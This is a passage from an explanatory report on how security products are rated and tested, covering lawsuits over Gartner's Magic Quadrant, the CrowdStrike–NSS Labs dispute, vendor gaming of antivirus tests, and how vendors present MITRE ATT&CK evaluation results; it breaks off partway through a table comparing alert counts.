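The first figure counts people and the second counts views, so the reprints may not have had more than four times as many readers. But the two audiences would be the same size only if readers of the online reprints opened them four or five times each, on average. So more people probably saw the report through a vendor that paid to distribute it than through a subscription.

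These figures cover one report in one market, and reprints might account for a very different share of a more popular chart's readers. Still, they suggest that a large part of the audience, unlike subscribers, may see only the charts vendors choose to distribute.

### Why the evidence of pay-to-play fell short

NetScout sued Gartner for defamation and under Connecticut's law against unfair trade practices. It called Gartner's business model "extortionate by its very nature", as iTnews reported in *Vendor sues Gartner over Magic Quadrant*, and compared Gartner's conflict of interest to the one between research and investment banking that American regulators had acted against in 2003. The unfair-practices claim survived Gartner's first attempt to have the case dismissed, in December 2015, according to NetScout's *Rejects Gartner's Attempt to Dismiss Case* (2015), but NetScout still needed evidence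 to prove it.

NetScout's expert found a correlation between what vendors spent on consulting and how Gartner ranked them, but only by leaving out the two biggest spenders, both of which Gartner had ranked level with NetScout or below it. The expert replied that the two had done better in Magic Quadrants for other markets. The trial judge called the omission "manipulation of evidence", and the Connecticut Supreme Court agreed that the analysis raised no factual question for a jury.

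The expert had removed the biggest spenders, among whom a pay-to-play scheme should be easiest to see. But even an analysis of every vendor could not have settled whether payment affected the ratings. A weak vendor may buy a lot of advice because it is weak, and the advice may lift it from a very poor position to a slightly better one. Spending and rank would then show no correlation, although payment had changed the result. Neither side compared vendors of similar quality that had spent different amounts.

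NetScout knew the total that other vendors had paid Gartner for consulting, but the trial court barred it from demanding documents about Gartner's relationships with them. NetScout did not challenge this order on appeal or explain what more it needed to establish a correlation. The judges therefore saw much of what Gartner's staff wrote about NetScout, which didn't pay, but little evidence about the paying vendors.

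The remaining evidence was ambiguous. Singhal testified that an analyst had told him to spend more on marketing, which he took as "code" for buying Gartner's services. The judges thought it could have been ordinary advice. Marketing does count towards a vendor's position on both axes, so the analyst may have meant it literally. The judges also noted that Gartner publicly disclosed that it sold consulting to some of the vendors it ranked, which let readers take the conflict into account. That is a reasonable legal standard, but in the coin-jar experiment people who knew of a conflict still discounted the advice too little.

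### Ratings as opinion

The defamation claim would probably have failed even with better statistics. In American law, a company cannot win a defamation case over a pure opinion, only over a statement that asserts or implies a fact. Courts consider whether the audience would expect a fact or an evaluation, how precise the wording is, and whether anyone could check the claim. In one case that the Connecticut judges cited, a critic's low opinion of a restaurant was protected, but his claim that it served Peking duck in one dish instead of the traditional three could be true or false.

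The judges ruled that Gartner's entire report was protected opinion, because analysts had chosen the criteria and weights by judgement and nobody could verify whether a vendor was "struggling" or had a "limited" ability to expand. The trial judge had considered some of these phrases factual, but ruled for Gartner because NetScout had not shown that Gartner knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored whether they were.

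Federal courts in California had already protected the Magic Quadrant in a case that began in 2009. ZL Technologies, a maker of email-archiving software, sued because Gartner had rated it a Niche Player every year since 2005, while rating its much larger competitor Symantec a Leader. ZL claimed damages of at least $132 million, according to Research Live (2009). According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc* (2009), ZL alleged that its software searched far faster than Symantec's, that Gartner had tested neither product, and that the ratings favoured vendors with large marketing budgets. ZL also alleged that Oracle, which resold ZL's software, spoke of being "Gartnered" when a customer refused to look at a product because of its ranking.

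The judge, Jeremy Fogel, dismissed the complaint but let ZL revise it. ZL then added a version of the milder pay-to-play charge. It alleged that vendors paid $25,000 or more a year for a subscription that included time with analysts, and used that time to learn what the analysts thought and adapt their presentations. ZL said a vendor that gave only a free briefing learned nothing about the analyst's views. Fogel (2010) dismissed the case again in *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc.*, and an appeal failed in 2011. He had to assume ZL's factual allegations were true, but held that an economic bias does not remove the legal protection for pure opinion. The case ended before either side had to produce evidence, so it cannot show whether Gartner was biased.

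Readers of Gartner's ratings can learn more from its defence than from the outcome. ZL had quoted a Gartner vice president who boasted that analysts no longer "just place dots" but used "a much more rigorous mathematical model". In court, Gartner explained that the model combined 15 subjective criteria, and that its inputs came from vendors and their references, "not verifiable testing". The 2009 report was based on more than 1,000 conversations with Gartner's customers, over 70 with references supplied by vendors, and a survey of the vendors. In *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner Group, Inc* (2011), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit noted that only one of the 15 criteria directly concerned the product, and that nothing suggested Gartner had tested any products.

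Vagueness helped Gartner in both cases. ZL argued that "Niche Player" meant to buyers that the company was unfocused and outperformed nobody. Fogel answered that Gartner's definition also covers successful specialists and newcomers. This ambiguity makes the label less useful to buyers, but it also made the label hard to prove false. By contrast, Fogel observed that Gartner's statement about which email systems ZL's software supported was factual, and that Gartner could correct it if it was wrong.

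### What Gartner's victory established

In September 2020, after NetScout's deadline for a further appeal had passed, Gartner said that the case "has affirmed the independence and objectivity of our research" and that readers could rely on its methods to be "completely objective and independent".

The Connecticut Supreme Court held only that NetScout had produced no credible evidence that the rankings in the 2014 report depended on spending. This is a real success for Gartner, because NetScout had years to make its case and had obtained internal emails. But the ruling covers one report in one market, and it does not show that the charge was false. That would have required evidence about how Gartner treated paying vendors, which the courts never examined in any depth.

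The judges nearly contradicted what Gartner had announced about its objectivity. They compared its claims to be objective and impartial to "puffery", vague self-praise that nobody can prove true or false and that a reasonable person does not rely on. They wrote that a sensible purchaser of Gartner's research would understand that comparative ratings "cannot be strictly objective".

The judges limited their ruling to defamation claims by a rated vendor, and warned that other plaintiffs with other claims might do better. They cited lawsuits in which courts had allowed fraud or misrepresentation claims against credit rating agencies that said they were independent. A subscriber who bought the wrong product because of a rating would also be in a different position from NetScout. However, the judges suspected that product ratings differ from bond ratings, which are widely regarded as technical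 predictions. A rater that presents its scores as standardised measurements may therefore take on more legal risk than one that offers opinions.

### CrowdStrike's attempt to stop a test

Vendors have more grounds to dispute a test than an analyst's opinion, because whether a security product blocked an attack is a question of fact. NSS Labs, a laboratory in Austin, Texas, ran public tests of competing products and sold the reports. It charged $2,500 for a full comparison or $750 for the report on one company, according to the Orange County Business Journal. It also tested products privately for vendors and promised never to publish those results.

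CrowdStrike, which sells software called Falcon that protects computers from intruders, hired NSS Labs for a private test in April 2016. CrowdStrike considered the results inaccurate and was not satisfied with a second round either. While the two companies were discussing a third, NSS Labs said it would include Falcon in a public test. CrowdStrike refused to take part, and NSS Labs obtained the software through another company, Constellation. On 10 February 2017, four days before NSS Labs was due to present its results at a major security conference, CrowdStrike asked a federal court to stop it.

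CrowdStrike relied partly on its licence, which barred customers from letting third parties use Falcon and from carrying out "any competitive analysis". Terms like these can prevent independent testing altogether, since a laboratory must get the software from the vendor or from one of its customers. In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware found no evidence that NSS Labs had known of Constellation's contract. He reasoned that if anyone had broken it, Constellation had. To show that the public has an interest in assessments of products, he also cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids clauses in standard contracts that forbid customers to assess a product's performance. He did not rule on whether CrowdStrike's clause was valid.

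The judge refused the request on 13 February. NSS Labs' business would be in jeopardy, he wrote, if a company could block publication whenever it questioned a test. A vendor with that power could let only good results appear, as a rating shopper does. If the results were wrong, CrowdStrike could rebut them in public.

NSS Labs published the results the next day, as SecurityWeek reported in *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results*. Falcon came 12th out of 13 products and was one of two rated "Caution". Cylance, a competitor that came third, issued a press release about its "Recommended" rating.

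About two years later, CrowdStrike and NSS Labs settled. NSS Labs apologised for publishing inaccurate results and said its testing was incomplete and it had not properly configured Falcon with its prevention features switched on, according to SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing*. The terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far the apology reflects what NSS Labs believed rather than what it had to say to end the dispute. But the error it described is specific and would have lowered Falcon's score. The judge who had called the data "likely true" had only a few days and could not have discovered the error.

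The judge's suggestion that CrowdStrike rebut the results also worked less well than he had hoped. CrowdStrike immediately called them wrong, but buyers could not tell whether to believe the laboratory or a vendor with an obvious reason to complain. The judge had accepted that a delay would make the report worthless because security products change so quickly. For the same reason, an apology two years later was of little use to anyone who had chosen a product in 2017.

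### The fight over advance notice

In September 2018, NSS Labs sued three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, along with the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include vendors and laboratories. NSS Labs claimed that vendors had agreed to boycott any laboratory that did not follow AMTSO's new testing standard, and to use licence terms to prevent comparative tests. NSS Labs' settlement with CrowdStrike removed that company from the case, which continued against the others.

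The standard left laboratories free to choose their methods but required them to send vendors a test plan in advance. NSS Labs argued that vendors would use the plan to tailor their products to the attacks in the test, which would be criteria gaming. AMTSO argued that secretive or unfair tests waste vendors' money and divert them from detecting real threats, and that communication makes tests fairer. The CrowdStrike episode partly supports AMTSO, because a conversation about settings might have prevented the mistake NSS Labs later apologised for. But a laboratory can agree a product's settings with the vendor without revealing which attacks it will use.

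AMTSO conceded that it had more vendor members than testers. This mattered because federal law protects standards bodies from the strictest antitrust rule only if their procedures balance the interests of different groups. That rule makes some agreements illegal whatever their purpose. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), the U.S. Department of Justice urged the court not to assume that AMTSO qualified for the protection. It pointed out that a 70% voting requirement does not produce a real consensus if one group holds most of the votes. The department took no position on whether there had been a boycott.

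The most concrete allegation concerned a Symantec employee, Mark Kennedy. In May 2018, according to the complaint, he emailed AMTSO's members that Symantec would use the standard for all tests it commissioned, and would not deal with testing companies that did not follow it. A single company may choose its suppliers, however, and NSS Labs had to show an agreement between several. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *NSS Labs, Inc. v. Symantec Corporation*, Judge Beth Labson Freeman found in August 2019 that the complaint fell short for several reasons:

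- ESET had voted against the standard, and NSS Labs gave no facts to suggest that it had joined a conspiracy.
- The standard was voluntary, and NSS Labs was still testing without following it.
- NSS Labs did not state whether Symantec and ESET made up 1% or 100% of its potential customers among vendors, so the effect of a boycott was unclear.

NSS Labs filed a new complaint with Freeman's permission, then dropped the case on 3 December before she had ruled on it. Symantec's lawyers, Wilson Sonsini (2019), called this a win for their client. But NSS Labs kept the right to sue again, as the same court confirmed in *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc* (2020). No court ever decided whether vendors had agreed to shut NSS Labs out.

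NSS Labs closed on 15 October 2020. Its chief executive told staff on a conference call that afternoon, and they received no severance pay, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Abrupt Shutdown Leaves Many Unanswered Questions* (2020). The company blamed Covid-19, but former employees said its financial troubles had begun well before the pandemic, according to SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil*. The same article reported that a private equity firm had quietly bought the company in October 2019. Legal costs and lost business from vendors may have contributed to the closure, but neither the company's notice nor these articles establish that they did. In 2021 another rating organisation, CyberRatings.org, agreed to acquire NSS Labs' reports from 2013 to 2020, which it now offers free in an online *Research Library*.

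## What analysts, vendors and buyers report

The NetScout emails show how Gartner's staff discussed a vendor that bought none of their consulting. Researchers who watched analysts, vendors and buyers at work, and former insiders who have written about their jobs, can say more about companies that do pay. Nearly all of these people have a stake in the account they give, and most of the fieldwork took place outside the security market.

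### A customer who worked on his supplier's rating

In *The Sociology of a Market Analysis Tool*, Pollock and Williams followed one Magic Quadrant, on business software for a sector they do not name, for a year in the mid-2000s. Pollock attended industry conferences, questioned analysts, vendors and buyers, and collected Gartner's documents. His richest source was an IT manager's email account. The manager, whom the researchers call Sergio, gave them access for a year, and they gathered hundreds of messages between him, Gartner's analysts and a software vendor.

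They also interviewed the marketing director of "SoleSys", a vendor that Gartner regularly rated as a Leader. When asked whether SoleSys marketed itself to Gartner, he laughed and objected to the word. He said Gartner sent a questionnaire, and the company's answers ran to about 50 pages, from product strategy to individual features. He attributed the company's position to that work. His account is compatible with an honest assessment, but it shows how much the rating draws on a vendor's description of itself.

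Sergio's employer was installing a customer-management system from another vendor, "SoftCo", which Gartner placed in the bottom left of the chart, among the Niche Players. Sergio had recently become a Gartner client and spoke to its analyst "Bob" roughly every two weeks. He learned that Gartner was watching SoftCo's work at three organisations, including his own, and that the results would affect SoftCo's position on the chart. His project had been struggling, so he reminded SoftCo's executives that Gartner was watching, and SoftCo sent him better staff.

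As the launch approached, serious problems appeared and some of Sergio's team asked for a delay. He resisted, partly because he feared a worse rating would lead SoftCo to stop investing in software for his sector. He told colleagues they would go live without adequate testing. They missed the first date, launched soon afterwards with many faults unresolved, and then had to shut the system down for several days.

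Sergio told Bob that the project was "continuing to go really well" and that he had postponed the launch to allow more testing. Pollock and Williams present this message as his way of breaking the news after the shutdown, but it describes the launch as still to come, so he may have written it earlier. Either way, he left out the problems, which an analyst judging SoftCo's "ability to execute" most needed to know about. Here a customer gamed the criteria, and a rule about vendors' payments would not have prevented it.

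It doesn't seem to have worked. When Sergio met Bob at a conference, Bob had already heard from another customer that her SoftCo project was £2 million over budget before installation had begun. Sergio blamed her organisation's inexperience. Bob replied that SoftCo had once assigned only ten people to write its software for the sector, when the smallest American competitors had 50 or 60, and that it still had no more than about 25. Sergio conceded. In the next chart SoftCo had moved up slightly but had not overtaken anyone.

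Bob could resist Sergio's version because he had other sources. But talking to more customers helps only if their biases differ, and customers who have already bought a product all have a reason to want its maker to do well. Bob also chose whom to listen to. One IT director, a former president of a SoftCo user group, complained that the analyst covering his sector had never called him. The researchers treat this as a sign that Gartner's network was selective, though the director also said that SoftCo had wanted him to join a call with the analyst and he hadn't wanted to.

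### Why buyers used a chart they doubted

The people Pollock and Williams observed joked that the Magic Quadrant might be flawed. Sergio warned SoftCo that IT directors in his sector would know Gartner's opinions, "though whether we would agree with them is something else". He still sent the chart to colleagues and pointed out that SoftCo had improved but remained well behind its competitors.

Sergio's reasoning shows how a rating can stay influential even when its readers doubt it. If he expected other buyers to avoid SoftCo because of the chart, he had to worry about SoftCo's future sales, and so about the software he had already bought, whether or not he thought the chart was right. Wide use of a rating is therefore poor evidence that buyers find it accurate.

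Pollock and Williams call the chart's influence "performativity", meaning that a tool helps to create the market it describes. The idea comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some statements do things as well as describe them. For example, saying "I do" at a wedding is part of getting married. Sociologists later applied the idea to economic theories that traders adopt and act on.

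Gartner's analysts were open about wanting to change how people bought software. In a conference speech that Pollock attended, a senior analyst argued that buyers had traditionally compared functions and cost, but that most packages now had similar functions and organisations kept them for many years. He said buyers should therefore judge the vendor too, and that its vision and ability to execute were "about half of what your criteria should be". SoftCo had adopted the same vocabulary, and one of its executives wrote that the company needed to move "North" on one axis and "East" on the other.

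An executive may use Gartner's terms simply because he is discussing a Gartner chart, so his use of them is weak evidence that the market had changed. The actions of SoftCo and Sergio are stronger evidence. SoftCo, the vendor, moved skilled staff to a project that Gartner was watching, and Sergio, its customer, took risks with his own organisation's systems to protect SoftCo's position.

A rating can change a market, an effect called performativity, and still be informative. A performative rating is different because it rewards the appearance of meeting its criteria. If SoftCo had responded to Gartner's criticism by improving all its installations, the chart would have changed the market and SoftCo would have deserved its better position. If it had improved only the three projects Gartner was watching, an analyst who judged the company by those projects would have overrated it.

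A rating can also help cause the success it seems to predict. Suppose two vendors are equally good, but only one is rated a Leader. Buyers shortlist that vendor, its revenue grows, and it can afford to keep developing its product. Five years later the rating looks like a good prediction, although the analysts had not detected any difference in quality.

### Testimony about money

Former and current Gartner analysts reject the claim that vendors can buy a position. Rich Mogull, a former Gartner security analyst, writes in *The Gartner Tax and Magic Quadrants* (2013) that in seven years at the firm he never saw a manager ask an analyst to change a rating because a client had spent more. He had left more than six years earlier. He adds that many analysts disliked vendors, and that a vendor that tried to use its spending as leverage was more likely to hurt its position.

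Mogull also says that analysts once earned extra for taking part in strategy days, the advisory sessions that Gartner sells to vendors, and that some were "basically doubling their salary" this way. He says a few used what was effectively blackmail to make vendors buy more. He thinks Gartner stopped the extra pay in about 2001, around the time he became an analyst. This part of his account is more credible because it hurts the company he is defending, but he was recalling events from about 12 years earlier.

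Mogull, who had left Gartner by 2007, writes that analysts' pay did not depend at all on what vendors spent. According to the Connecticut Supreme Court, revenue counted in analysts' job reviews around 2013. These accounts appear to conflict, but Gartner may have changed its policy between those dates, or it may have counted sales in job reviews without linking an analyst's pay to any particular vendor's spending. Neither source describes Gartner's current rules.

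Pressure may also come through salespeople. In CloudPundit's *Vendors, Magic Quadrants, and client status*, a 2012 blog post, the Gartner analyst Lydia Leong told vendors that those who tried to use their spending as leverage were "likely to be laughed at". She asked them not to plead their case through Gartner's account executives, and warned the executives that analysts might report them to the ombuds office. She published the post to avoid emailing the same message to many people, which suggests that such attempts were common. Her account of analysts resisting pressure is hard to reconcile with the NetScout emails, in which an analyst himself complained to an account executive that a vendor wasn't buying.

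Paying clients get more of an analyst's time. According to Mogull, any vendor can brief an analyst about once a quarter, but clients get longer and more frequent calls, and a strategy day lets them build a personal relationship. He thinks this can subtly influence an analyst over time, but that a clever vendor can achieve much the same without spending anything.

Gartner has described the benefits of being a client in different ways. In 2009 its ombuds office wrote that anyone could brief its analysts, but that "the key missing ingredient is feedback, which only clients get". Clients could test ideas on analysts and hear their reactions to product plans. In June 2025 Gartner stated that client status never influences whether it includes a vendor or how it rates one. Analysts may advise clients on market trends and business problems, but may not comment on a vendor's briefing materials.

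These rules forbid direct coaching, but general advice can still help a vendor's rating. An analyst can tell a client what buyers will want next year without mentioning the Magic Quadrant, even though "market understanding" is one of its criteria. A vendor that then builds what buyers want deserves a better score, but one that only repeats the analyst's views in its next briefing may get the same score without understanding the market.

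Critics object mainly to this access. Real Story Group's *The Myth of Technology Analyst Independence* concedes that vendors typically can't buy their way into ratings charts, but compares their paid access to political lobbying. It also argues that analysts will be reluctant to criticise a vendor for following a plan they helped to write. Real Story Group sells research only to technology buyers, so it gains customers if buyers distrust firms that also serve vendors. It says that advising vendors brings in up to half or more of an analyst firm's revenue, well above the share Gartner reports.

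Mogull and Real Story Group both believe that vendors cannot simply buy a position and that clients get valuable access. They disagree about how much the access matters, and neither offers data on ratings before and after a vendor became a client.

Gartner could provide such data but keeps its client list confidential. In its 2009 statement, Gartner said that most vendors in Magic Quadrants were clients in some way, even if only by exhibiting at its events, so a chart full of clients proves little. If 16 of the 20 vendors on a chart were clients and analysts picked five Leaders at random, four would be clients on average.

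### What analyst relations teams do

The fullest account of analyst relations comes from research inside the profession's association, the Institute for Industry Analyst Relations, which represents about 60 large technology vendors. *Conforming or transforming?* (Pollock, D'Adderio and colleagues, 2018) draws on about 300 hours of observation and more than 60 interviews with people at research firms and vendors. Pollock's *Appendix Research Design and Methods* reports that the project later grew to about 800 hours at the institute's events and over 140 interviews, including more than 26 with current or former Gartner analysts.

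Pollock joined the institute's board and organised its annual awards for analysts, and one of his co-authors on the 2018 paper listed the institute as his affiliation. These ties got the researchers into meetings closed to outsiders, but may also have made them more willing to accept the profession's view of its own importance. The specialists they interviewed sell their ability to influence analysts, so they have good reason to remember their successes more than their failures.

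A large vendor may face as many as 50 evaluations that could sway its customers, so its analyst relations team ranks analysts by how much attention they deserve. At one vendor's briefing, the team reserved the whole front row for Gartner analysts, including those who did not cover the vendor. Some smaller research firms complained to Pollock and colleagues that these rankings made it harder to get access to vendors. A rated party can thus weaken a less influential rater by giving it less access, without trying to change its opinion.

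Vendors usually begin preparing for a rating several months before the deadline. Their teams collect facts from across the company and turn engineers' technical descriptions into explanations of how the product solves business problems. A former Gartner analyst who now advises vendors said his team acts "like a pre-filter", telling product staff which information to supply and which to leave out. He assumed that the analyst on the phone might be reading email during the presentation. This filtering saves a busy analyst time, but it can also remove facts that would count against the product.

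Another specialist, interviewed in 2009, said his company went from being left out of a Magic Quadrant to being placed among the Leaders. His team used "inquiries", the one-to-one calls that Gartner sells to clients, to find out what the analyst did not know or had misunderstood, and then supplied the missing information and corrected the errors. This is the clearest example in the research of paid access helping a vendor. But it is one person's memory of a success, and it doesn't show whether the company improved its product or only the analyst's understanding of it.

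The same specialist helped to persuade Gartner to create a Magic Quadrant for a technology that it had covered in a different kind of report. He knew that Gartner required a market to have enough revenue and enough vendors, so he gathered the figures and checked with other vendors that they would qualify. He acknowledged that "some hefty vendors" were pushing for the change too. The figures may well have been accurate, but a vendor that helps to define a market can steer the definition towards its own strengths.

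Vendors also adopt the labels that analysts invent. In *Industry Analysts* (Williams and Pollock, 2015), a Gartner analyst compares naming a market to drawing a starting line that everyone else lines up behind. Vendors see how Gartner has defined the market and announce that they belong in it. A shared label lets buyers compare similar products, unless vendors apply it to products that don't do what the label implies.

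Vendors used to routinely choose friendly customers as references. Gartner stopped requiring vendors to supply references for Magic Quadrants in April 2021, according to Influencer Relations' *Beyond the Dot*, so this probably matters less now. Vendors can also seek reviews from friendly customers. In *Not-so-Magic Quadrant*, Chapple reported in 2018 that many vendors were putting "huge effort" into generating customer reviews. He also cited a survey that found the time vendors spent on a Magic Quadrant had risen by 30% in two years, although Gartner has since shortened its questionnaire.

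Timing can also help a vendor, since a feature released just before a report's "as of" date still counts towards the rating. Mogull advised vendors not to book strategy days too close to a Magic Quadrant, because doing so could look like an attempt to cheat.

The table sorts these practices by their usual effect into useful information, persuasion and criteria gaming. Useful information is something true and relevant that the analyst learns about the vendor or its product, and persuasion changes how the analyst sees facts that are already available.

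| Practice | Usual category | When it belongs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in an analyst's knowledge | Useful information | Gaming, if the product cannot do what the vendor claims |
| Releasing a feature before the "as of" date | Useful information | Gaming, if the feature is unfinished |
| Asking customers to post reviews | Useful information | Gaming, if the vendor asks only satisfied customers |
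| Presenting technical features as business benefits | Persuasion | Useful information, if the analyst had missed a real benefit |
| Building a personal relationship with an analyst | Persuasion | Useful information, if the analyst learns new facts |
| Adopting an analyst's market label | Persuasion | Gaming, if the product does not fit the label |
| Lobbying for a new market category | Persuasion | Useful information, if buyers already treat it as a separate market |
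| Offering only satisfied customers as references | Criteria gaming | Useful information, if the analyst can choose from all customers |

Readers of the chart cannot tell which of these practices contributed to a vendor's position. Analysts can find out more by asking for a demonstration or calling other customers, but they may never learn about an unhappy customer the vendor chose not to mention.

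### Recent complaints

Security chiefs rarely describe in public how they use these charts, so the recent criticism comes mainly from people with something to sell. In *Gartner’s Flaws Exposed by IBM’s Collapse, Again* (2026), the security vendor Fluency Security calls IBM's QRadar "Another Gartner Failure". QRadar collects and analyses security records from across a company's network. Fluency Security argues that choosing such a system commits a company for five to ten years, and that buyers reasonably expect a Leader to remain a good choice for that long.

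This is a sensible objection to how buyers read the label. Gartner rates vendors at a particular date, but its "Completeness of Vision" axis gives readers reason to think about the future. One disappointing Leader doesn't show that the ratings are poor forecasts, since some well-rated products will fail under any rating method. To test the forecasts, someone would have to compare how often Leaders' products and lower-rated vendors' products decline.

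Gartner's ratings also draw complaints outside security. In *Why the 2026 Conversational AI Gartner Magic Quadrant Doesn’t Add Up*, Fisher (2026) interviewed Wayne Butterfield, who had accused Gartner of treating vendors' acquisitions inconsistently in its chart for conversational AI. Butterfield's post drew nearly 100,000 views and about 500 comments, most in agreement. The response shows that distrust of the chart extends well beyond the vendors that lost a place on it, but people who already dislike a rating are also more likely to comment on a post attacking it.

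## What product tests show about gaming and withdrawal

Vendors can game product tests, even though these tests rely more on measurement than on an analyst's judgement. Vendors usually choose the settings of the products they submit, often know in advance what the test will involve, and can stay out of many tests. They can therefore get better published results without improving the software their customers use.

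### Antivirus products configured for the laboratory

The clearest known case of a company gaming the criteria of security tests became public on 30 April 2015. Three antivirus laboratories, AV-Comparatives in Austria, AV-TEST in Germany and Virus Bulletin in Britain, jointly announced that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had sent them products that behaved differently from the ones its customers used.

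Qihoo's software contained several detection engines, including one from the Romanian company Bitdefender and Qihoo's own, called QVM. The copies Qihoo submitted for testing had Bitdefender's engine switched on and QVM switched off. Customers in its main markets received the opposite settings. According to the laboratories' test data, the customers' version gave considerably weaker protection and was more likely to raise false alarms.

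Testers normally leave a product on its default settings because most users do, and Qihoo took advantage of this by changing the defaults in the copies it submitted. The laboratories found the difference by comparing those copies with the ones offered to ordinary users. Downloading the product from Qihoo's websites might not have revealed it, because the company had also posted the test version on pages that looked public. After repeated questions, Qihoo confirmed that the settings differed. The laboratories revoked the awards they had given it that year.

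Within a week they did the same to Tencent, another Chinese company, for a different kind of gaming. Some of its products contained changes that improved their speed test results, but the laboratories concluded that these changes did little for users and could weaken their protection. Tencent had put the changes in its public versions too, so the laboratories could not have found them by comparing test and public copies, and had to work out what the software was doing and why.

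These cases don't show how common the practice was, since the laboratories could count only the vendors they caught.

AMTSO, the standards body that NSS Labs later sued, adopted its testing standard in 2018. *Q4 2018 Endpoint Protection Test Plan* (Edwards, Dumitrascu and colleagues, 2018) applied the first version of the standard to a test by the British laboratory SE Labs. AMTSO's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test Plan 2026* (2026) also sets out a dispute process and formal attestations.

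AMTSO can then certify the finished report. SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report* (2026) describes this as checking that "we say what we're going to do; do it; and can prove it". Certification makes it harder for a laboratory to change its method after seeing the results, as Gartner's analysts did with their weights in the NetScout case. It protects less against a vendor like Qihoo, because a laboratory can follow its plan exactly and still test a product that no customer has.

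### How a MITRE evaluation works

MITRE, the American non-profit, tests endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which record activity on an organisation's computers and look for signs of an intruder. MITRE also maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods that real attackers use. ATT&CK groups these methods into tactics, such as stealing passwords, and techniques, which are particular ways of carrying out a tactic.

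For each evaluation, MITRE's staff study the methods and malware of a real group of attackers, write tools that imitate them, and stage an intrusion on an imaginary victim's network, according to Trifiletti in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. Another team examines the traces of the intrusion to establish what a good product should detect.

Vendors learn the theme of the attack months in advance. MITRE (2024) announced on 30 January 2024 that its next round of tests would cover ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and North Korean attacks on Apple computers. Vendors could apply until 30 April, and testing began in the third quarter, according to the timetable in MITRE Engenuity's call for participation (2024). Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) calls this "a kind of open-book test".

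MITRE is this open because it designed the evaluations partly to help vendors improve. A vendor that learns to detect a real group's methods may protect its customers better. Preparing for the test becomes gaming if the product detects only MITRE's imitation of the group, or if the improvements never reach customers.

The test takes several days for each vendor. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes the 2024 round. MITRE first ran the attacks to see what the product detected. The vendor then had a day to change the product's configuration, for example by adding detection rules or collecting more data, and try again. Finally, MITRE tested whether the product could block attacks. Blocking has to be tested separately from detection, because a product that blocked the first step of an attack would never face the later ones.

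For each step of the 2022 attack, MITRE put the product's response into one of five categories:

- **None:** the product recorded nothing about the step.
- **Telemetry:** it recorded the event but did not identify it as malicious.
- **General:** it identified the event as malicious or suspicious, but not its purpose.
- **Tactic:** it also identified what the attacker was trying to achieve.
- **Technique:** it identified both the purpose and the method.

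Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* illustrates the last three categories with a command that runs Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords. A product that flags the command as suspicious makes a general detection. If it also links the command to credential theft, it makes a tactic detection. For a technique detection, it must also report that the tool is copying credentials from the memory of a particular Windows process.

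MITRE labels detections that came late or appeared only after a configuration change. According to Kaspersky's guide to the categories, a late detection may come from an expert in the vendor's monitoring service. Unlike Qihoo's testers, readers are therefore warned which detections needed help and can discount them.

MITRE publishes the results for every step but does not rank the vendors. A company that owns no Apple computers may reasonably ignore half the results of the 2024 round, and a ranking would hide the choice of which results to count. But most readers want a summary, and because MITRE does not provide one, vendors write their own.

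### How vendors reach 100%

After MITRE's 2020 evaluation round, which imitated the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7, CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across all 20 steps of the attack. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared this claim with MITRE's data. The 20 steps contained 174 substeps. CrowdStrike's product missed 22 of them and recorded another 88 without raising an alarm.

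| What to count | Result |
|---|---|
| Steps detected, as CrowdStrike counted them | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Substeps the product recorded | 152 of 174 (87%) |
| Substeps for which it raised an alarm | 64 of 174 (37%) |

A product can easily score 100% on steps while missing many of their substeps. Suppose each of 20 steps has nine substeps, and a product has a 50% chance of detecting each substep. If the detections are independent, the product has a 1 in 512 chance of missing all nine substeps in a given step, and a 96% chance of detecting at least one substep in every step.

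CrowdStrike's way of counting makes some sense, because a security team doesn't need 174 alarms to learn that an intruder is in the network. One early, well-explained alarm may be enough. But readers of the advertisement couldn't see which count the company had chosen. Shen and colleagues found similar claims from other vendors.

These percentages don't show whether the product caught the steps that mattered most. Shen and colleagues redrew the 2022 attack as a network of causes and effects. In one event, a standard Windows program loaded a malicious file that the following steps depended on. A product that missed this event would struggle to connect the later activity to its origin. Missing another event, in which Microsoft Word loaded a different malicious file, broke no such connection, but the two misses count equally in a simple tally.

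Vendors have also disagreed about which categories to count. In the 2023 round, Palo Alto Networks was the only vendor to claim a perfect score based on alerts, according to Techzine. CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100%, but they included steps that their products had recorded without raising an alert, so a buyer comparing the three advertisements would have seen the same score.

After the 2024 round, Forrester warned buyers that a vendor advertising a 100% result was probably showing only the favourable results, using settings that no customer could tolerate, or treating a learning exercise as a competition. It added that many of the techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue can be innocent. Attackers open a command line on Unix computers, but administrators also do so every day, so a product that raised an alarm each time would score well but produce frequent false alarms.

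Even when the vendor counts fairly, a perfect score covers only the procedures MITRE tried. NetSPI, a security testing company, objects that these are a small selection of the possible procedures for each technique. For example, an attacker can steal passwords from memory with Mimikatz or with a tool written last week, and a product that detects one may not detect the other. This criticism applies to any test with a fixed list of attacks, but it matters more when vendors know roughly what will be on the list.

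### Counting the false alarms

Until 2024, a vendor could improve its results by making its product flag more activity as suspicious. According to Forrester, some products issued thousands of alerts in a single scenario. MITRE responded by adding harmless background activity, tracking false positives (harmless events that the product flags as malicious), and publishing the number and severity of each product's alerts. It also removed the telemetry category, which had allowed vendors to count records that triggered no alert as detections.

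Counting alerts can reverse the ranking of two products. Suppose 50 of 5,000 events come from an attack, and an analyst needs five minutes to check each alert.

| | Product A | Product B |
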